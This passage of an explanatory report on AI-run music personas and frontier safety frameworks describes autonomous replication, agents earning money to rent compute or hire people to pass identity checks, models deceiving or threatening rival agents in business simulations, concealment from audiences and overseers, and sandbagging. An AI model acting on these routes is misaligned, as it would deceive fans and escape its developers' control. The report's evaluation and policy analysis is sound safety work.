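| No recommendations | $1,200 | $800 in the long run | $3,000 |
| No payment from the platform | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |

Only withholding payment stops a scheme like Smith's, because labels and changes to recommendations don't affect bots. That wouldn't affect the influencer, whose money comes from another company. Instagram can hurt her operator far more by no longer showing her to new people, although her existing subscribers may stay for a while.

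Withholding payment also leaves more money for other musicians, because plays that don't count take no share of the royalty pool. YouTube withholds only subscription money, so a fully AI-generated track may still earn money from ads.

Spotify's policy gives operators little reason to disclose that a persona is AI. It leaves AI personas out of recommendations by default whether or not they disclose, so a band that discloses could immediately lose $1,800 a month that it would otherwise keep until Spotify reviewed its profile. Spotify is reviewing artists with larger audiences first. After a review, the only announced difference is that listeners who tap the badge can see whether the artist disclosed or Spotify made the decision. Spotify could change this by letting personas that disclose keep some recommendations, or by adding a penalty for those that don't.

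## How do autonomy evaluations treat an agent that earns money?

The leading AI developers used to list earning money among the abilities that could make a model dangerous. Their current safety frameworks mostly give it a minor role or don't mention it, and they usually assess persuasion separately. An agent that supported itself by entertaining people who thought it was human could be dangerous in a way that no single category covers.

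### Why evaluators care about income

An *autonomy evaluation* tests whether an AI system could act, earn money and keep running without human support. Developers can normally stop an agent because it runs on computers they control, but an agent with its own money could rent computers from somebody else. It could also pay people to do what it can't, such as pass an identity check.

In 2023, researchers at ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, described this danger as *autonomous replication and adaptation*. A system has this ability if it can earn more than it costs to run, use the profit to buy computing power, and install copies of itself on it. It must also adapt to changes, such as a bank tightening its checks, and be hard to shut down. The researchers mostly considered freelance work and cybercrime as sources of money, but royalties or subscriptions could fund a system equally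 well. Tests since then have mostly measured the separate skills, because it would be reckless to release a model to see whether it survives.

Even with money, an agent can't copy itself without its *weights*, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. An agent that runs on Claude or GPT uses the model through the developer's service and has no copy to install elsewhere. It would have to steal the weights or hand its business over to an open-weight model.

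### How earning lost its place

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the first three detailed frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies initially treated an AI's ability to acquire resources as a warning sign.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the most explicit about money. A model reached "medium" autonomy if it could reliably carry out a chain of actions and acquire resources, for example by completing a job on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. It reached "critical" if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. OpenAI would release a model that was still at medium after safeguards, so the ability to earn money did not by itself prevent release, but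 it would stop developing a model that was still at critical.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, treated early signs of self-replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. The relevant abilities included accumulating resources, for instance through fraud, and avoiding shutdown. Anthropic also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

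Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, had an autonomy threshold for a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them "to run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". Google DeepMind reasoned that such a model could expand its activity without running short of resources. It classed this as a misuse risk, in which a person directs the model, and left models that act against humans for a later version.

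All three companies then changed their approach. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a checkpoint that led to more testing but didn't automatically lead to stronger safeguards. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework covered misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims (AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025)). The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has no autonomy threshold.

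OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved replication to a list of "research categories", which OpenAI studies but doesn't use to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI said it didn't yet understand well enough how replication would lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Income alone would almost never reach that scale. Even the fictional Omega Team, at $100 million a day, would need nearly three years to earn $100 billion.

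The 2025 definition of replication also excludes harm that depends on abilities OpenAI tracks in other categories. An agent that stole money by hacking, for example, would fall under the cybersecurity category. The definition still covers an agent that supports itself by other means, such as scams or sales, and commits enough crimes to cause severe harm. An agent that ran a synthetic singer without breaking any laws would not meet the definition, however much money it earned.

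In August 2026, OpenAI said that it would revise this framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). It was still using the framework in September, when it rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*).

Anthropic's current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), doesn't use earning as a threshold either. It took effect in February and relies on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside reviews. Version 3.4, from July, keeps that structure. One of its thresholds covers models with access to sensitive systems and enough autonomy and cunning to sabotage them. An agent that runs a singer's accounts has little access to such systems.

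### Persuasion, dropped and added

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as a separate category. A model was rated medium if its writing was as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI noted that strongly persuasive material, such as a "highly polished podcast", normally takes a lot of human work, and was concerned that a model could make it at almost no cost.

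In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. It planned to handle them through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse (OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). Some critics objected, according to Fortune (2025). One critic, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a research category.

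Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for "harmful manipulation", as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. In the current version, a model reaches this threshold if it can substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory.

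The change has to happen "over the course of interactions with the model". That fits an AI influencer who answers private messages better than it fits a synthetic band, whose listeners don't interact with the model. It also isn't clear that a persona's fans would count as being in a high-stakes situation, unless the persona told them how to vote.

European rules have since led OpenAI to cover persuasion in its documents again. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025 and separate from the code on labels, names four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR (2025) built a framework around the same four risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must still meet the AI Act's underlying duties.

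The code's description of manipulation is the closest match for undisclosed AI entertainment, because it emphasizes cases where people don't know that something is influencing them or can't reasonably detect it. The code's description of loss of control includes self-replication and power-seeking. Earning money could be evidence of either, but the code doesn't list it as a category.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the EU code and a California law on advanced AI. It sets risk levels for loss of control but not for manipulation. OpenAI thinks it can often control manipulation better by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, since their effect depends on who sees them, but a developer can't monitor an operator who runs an open-weight model.

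### Hiding from the developer

In these frameworks, concealment nearly always means concealment from the people overseeing the model. Google DeepMind's stealth threshold, for example, is about whether a model could get around basic oversight and undermine human control. The monitoring OpenAI described in August 2026 looks for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards.

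Deceiving an audience is different from deceiving an overseer. Suppose the agent behind Mia, the imaginary synthetic singer, reports everything it does to its operator but tells fans that she is a 23-year-old from Leeds. A test of stealth would find no problem, because the agent has hidden nothing from its overseer. A test of honesty toward users might find one, but the fans may only read the model's posts, so they aren't necessarily its users.

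The highest of the three loss-of-control levels in OpenAI's 2026 framework includes both earning and hiding. A model at that level outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably rule out evasion. It can, for example, acquire resources while others actively try to stop it. The level below includes evading detection but doesn't mention resources. OpenAI describes most of these levels as exploratory.

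The table summarizes where each framework places the three abilities. "Hiding" includes any form of deception, whoever the target is.

| Framework | Earning | Persuading | Hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Part of replication | No threshold | Avoiding shutdown, as part of replication |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Part of autonomy | Own category | Part of persuasion |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Part of autonomy | No threshold | Left for a later version |
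| OpenAI, 2025 | Part of a research category | Outside the framework | Separate research category |
| EU code, 2025 | Not named | Own category | Part of both manipulation and loss of control |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Not named | Own threshold, exploratory | Own threshold |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Not named | No threshold | Part of sabotage |
| OpenAI, 2026, for regulators | Example at the top level of loss of control | Own category, no levels | Part of loss of control |

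No row in the table combines all three. OpenAI's 2023 framework came close because it tracked all of them, but it scored autonomy and persuasion separately. A model that scored medium on both would have qualified for release, even if the two abilities were more dangerous together.

The size of the harm also matters. OpenAI's 2026 framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a far lower threshold than in its 2025 framework. The Californian law covers AI conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be theft by false pretense if a person did it. This might include an agent that poses as a woman to sell subscriptions. But an agent earning $405,000 a month, Neuro-sama's estimated income, would need more than 200 years to take $1 billion from its fans.

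### Business simulations in system cards

A *system card* is the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Some of Anthropic's cards include the model's earnings in simulated businesses.

The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the model's final balance on the vending-machine test, about $8,000, as one of many measures of ability. Its alignment section, which covers whether the model behaves as intended, reports that Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other agents in a simulation when it was instructed to pursue one narrow goal. Two months later, the card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that an early version had made a rival business dependent on it for stock and then threatened to cut off the supply.

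In both cards, the deception counts as evidence about the model's character, and neither the deception nor the income is a capability threshold. Separating them makes some sense, because a high balance shows business skill and a lie told to get it shows something worse. But with the two results in different chapters, readers can't easily tell how much of the money came from lying. Evaluators could measure this by comparing simulation runs in which the agent lied with runs in which it didn't or, better, by making lies useless in half the runs.

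The simulations also leave out the audience. An agent running a vending machine deals with suppliers and customers, who care mostly about price. Nobody gets attached to the machine, and it makes little difference to customers whether a person or an AI ordered the soda.

### What the money would buy

The danger that ARC Evals described depends on an agent earning enough to pay for its own computers. In 2025, cloud companies rented out Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, for roughly $2 to $4 an hour. At $3 an hour per chip, a server with eight of them costs $576 a day. One such server can run many open-weight models, though the largest need more.

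The table converts incomes from earlier sections into time on that server. Several of these incomes are estimates or the operator's own claims, and only the simulated vending machine's is net of running costs.

| Case | Income a day | Server time it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI radio stations combined | $0.25 | 37 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra's simulated vending machine | $41 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
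| Emily Hart | $100 | 4 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2's five real businesses | $218 | 9 hours |
| Aitana López in her best month | $367 | 15 hours |
| The Velvet Sundown at its peak | $500 | 21 hours |
| Michael Smith's bots in 2019 | $3,667 | 6 servers all day |
| Neuro-sama in January 2026 | $13,500 | 23 servers all day |

Only López and The Velvet Sundown earned enough to keep a server running, and people managed both businesses. The agents that ran businesses themselves earned much less and couldn't have paid for a server even at half the price.

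This comparison may understate the agents' ability to cover the rent, because a server can run many of them at once. If each copy earned $41 a day, as in the vending simulation, 14 copies would roughly cover the rent. But 14 copies of a successful singer would compete for the same listeners, so the fourteenth would probably earn much less than the first.

An agent can also run far more cheaply on its developer's service. Running GPT-6 Astra for a simulated year cost $810, or $2.22 a day, which its vending income easily covered. Some agents may therefore already be able to cover their own running costs, but only while the developer lets them use its service. Renting a server would cost an agent like this about 260 times as much, unless it shared the server with others.

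An agent could more realistically buy human help. At $20 an hour, Emily Hart's $100 a day would buy five hours of a person's time, which is plenty to open accounts or pass identity checks. An agent with a small income could therefore get around some of the limits on what it may do long before it could run without its developer.

### Is earning a warning sign?

The case against testing for income is that useful agents need to earn money. A company that puts an agent in charge of a shop wants it to make a profit, and a threshold that treated profit as dangerous would flag the best products first. Results would also depend on market conditions, so the same agent might pass one month and fail the next because advertising had become cheaper.

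Income is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. OpenAI rated Astra critical for cybersecurity, yet the later GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales in Andon Labs' trial with real customers, partly out of caution. Anyone judging it by income alone would have mistaken that caution for a lack of ability.

An agent may not need income, because a system that can break into computers might steal computing power instead of renting it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Earning money to rent computing power is slower than stealing it and leaves a record of payments that an investigator can follow.

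These arguments work well against a test that measures only income. They are weaker when the agent earns its money from an audience and hides that it is an AI, because earning money, attracting an audience and concealment can support each other. The audience supplies the money, the agent uses it to pay for accounts and helpers, and the concealment stops platforms and fans from cutting the agent off. An agent that is unremarkable at each of the three could get acceptable scores on separate tests and still be hard to stop.

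Mowshowitz makes a related argument about replication. OpenAI doesn't track replication, because nobody has spelled out how it would cause severe harm by itself. He thinks it is a mistake to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". His argument is persuasive for an ability as general as keeping oneself running, but if applied too broadly it would justify testing every combination of abilities, and developers have limited time before a release.

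The case for testing entertainment is stronger than for most combinations because people have already made money from hidden AI personas, and an agent told to maximize income could find the method described online. No agent has earned enough from an audience to pay for a server, so the case depends on what a more capable agent might do. On present evidence, a separate capability threshold would be premature, but it would take developers little effort to add an audience to the business simulations they already use.

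### What a combined test would measure

Such a test would give an agent a synthetic singer to manage, a budget, a simulated audience, and instructions to earn money legally. The singer's profile would start with an "AI singer" label that the agent was free to remove. In half the runs, the label would have no effect on the audience. In the other half, it would reduce the singer's new followers by a third.

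The most informative result would be the difference between the two halves. Suppose the agent kept the label in 95 of 100 runs when the label didn't reduce its earnings, and in 70 of 100 when it did. The gap of 25 percentage points, give or take about 10, would estimate how often the agent hides that it is an AI in order to earn more. An agent that kept the label in 70 runs of each kind might just be careless about labels.

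The test could also measure how much extra profit the agent makes by concealing that it is an AI. In some runs, the software would stop the agent from removing its AI label, and those profits would be compared with profits from runs where the agent could remove it. A difference close to zero would mean that concealment doesn't help the agent fund itself.

How the agent uses its profit matters more than how much it earns. In a simulated test, the operator's instructions could allow spending on music and advertising, while the simulation also offered extra computing power, new accounts and people for hire. Buying a video editor's time would be ordinary business, but opening a second account in a false name or keeping money where the operator couldn't see it would be evidence of unauthorized resource acquisition. Near the end, the operator would tell the agent to close the business and return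 the money, and evaluators would record whether it did.

Persuasion is the hardest part to include, because simulated fans can't show whether real ones would change their minds. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers who agree in advance to follow several performers, some of them AI, without knowing which. An AI persona would make the same harmless factual claim to some of these fans and to a group of strangers, and the researchers would compare what share of each group believed it. Getting consent first would avoid the main objection to the secret experiment on Reddit.

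A model might recognize any of these situations as a test and behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI lists this behavior, called *sandbagging*, as another research category. An agent that removed the label, hid money and kept trading after an order to stop would have shown that it could do all three. A good result would be weaker evidence, since the agent might have behaved well only because it noticed that its fans weren't real.
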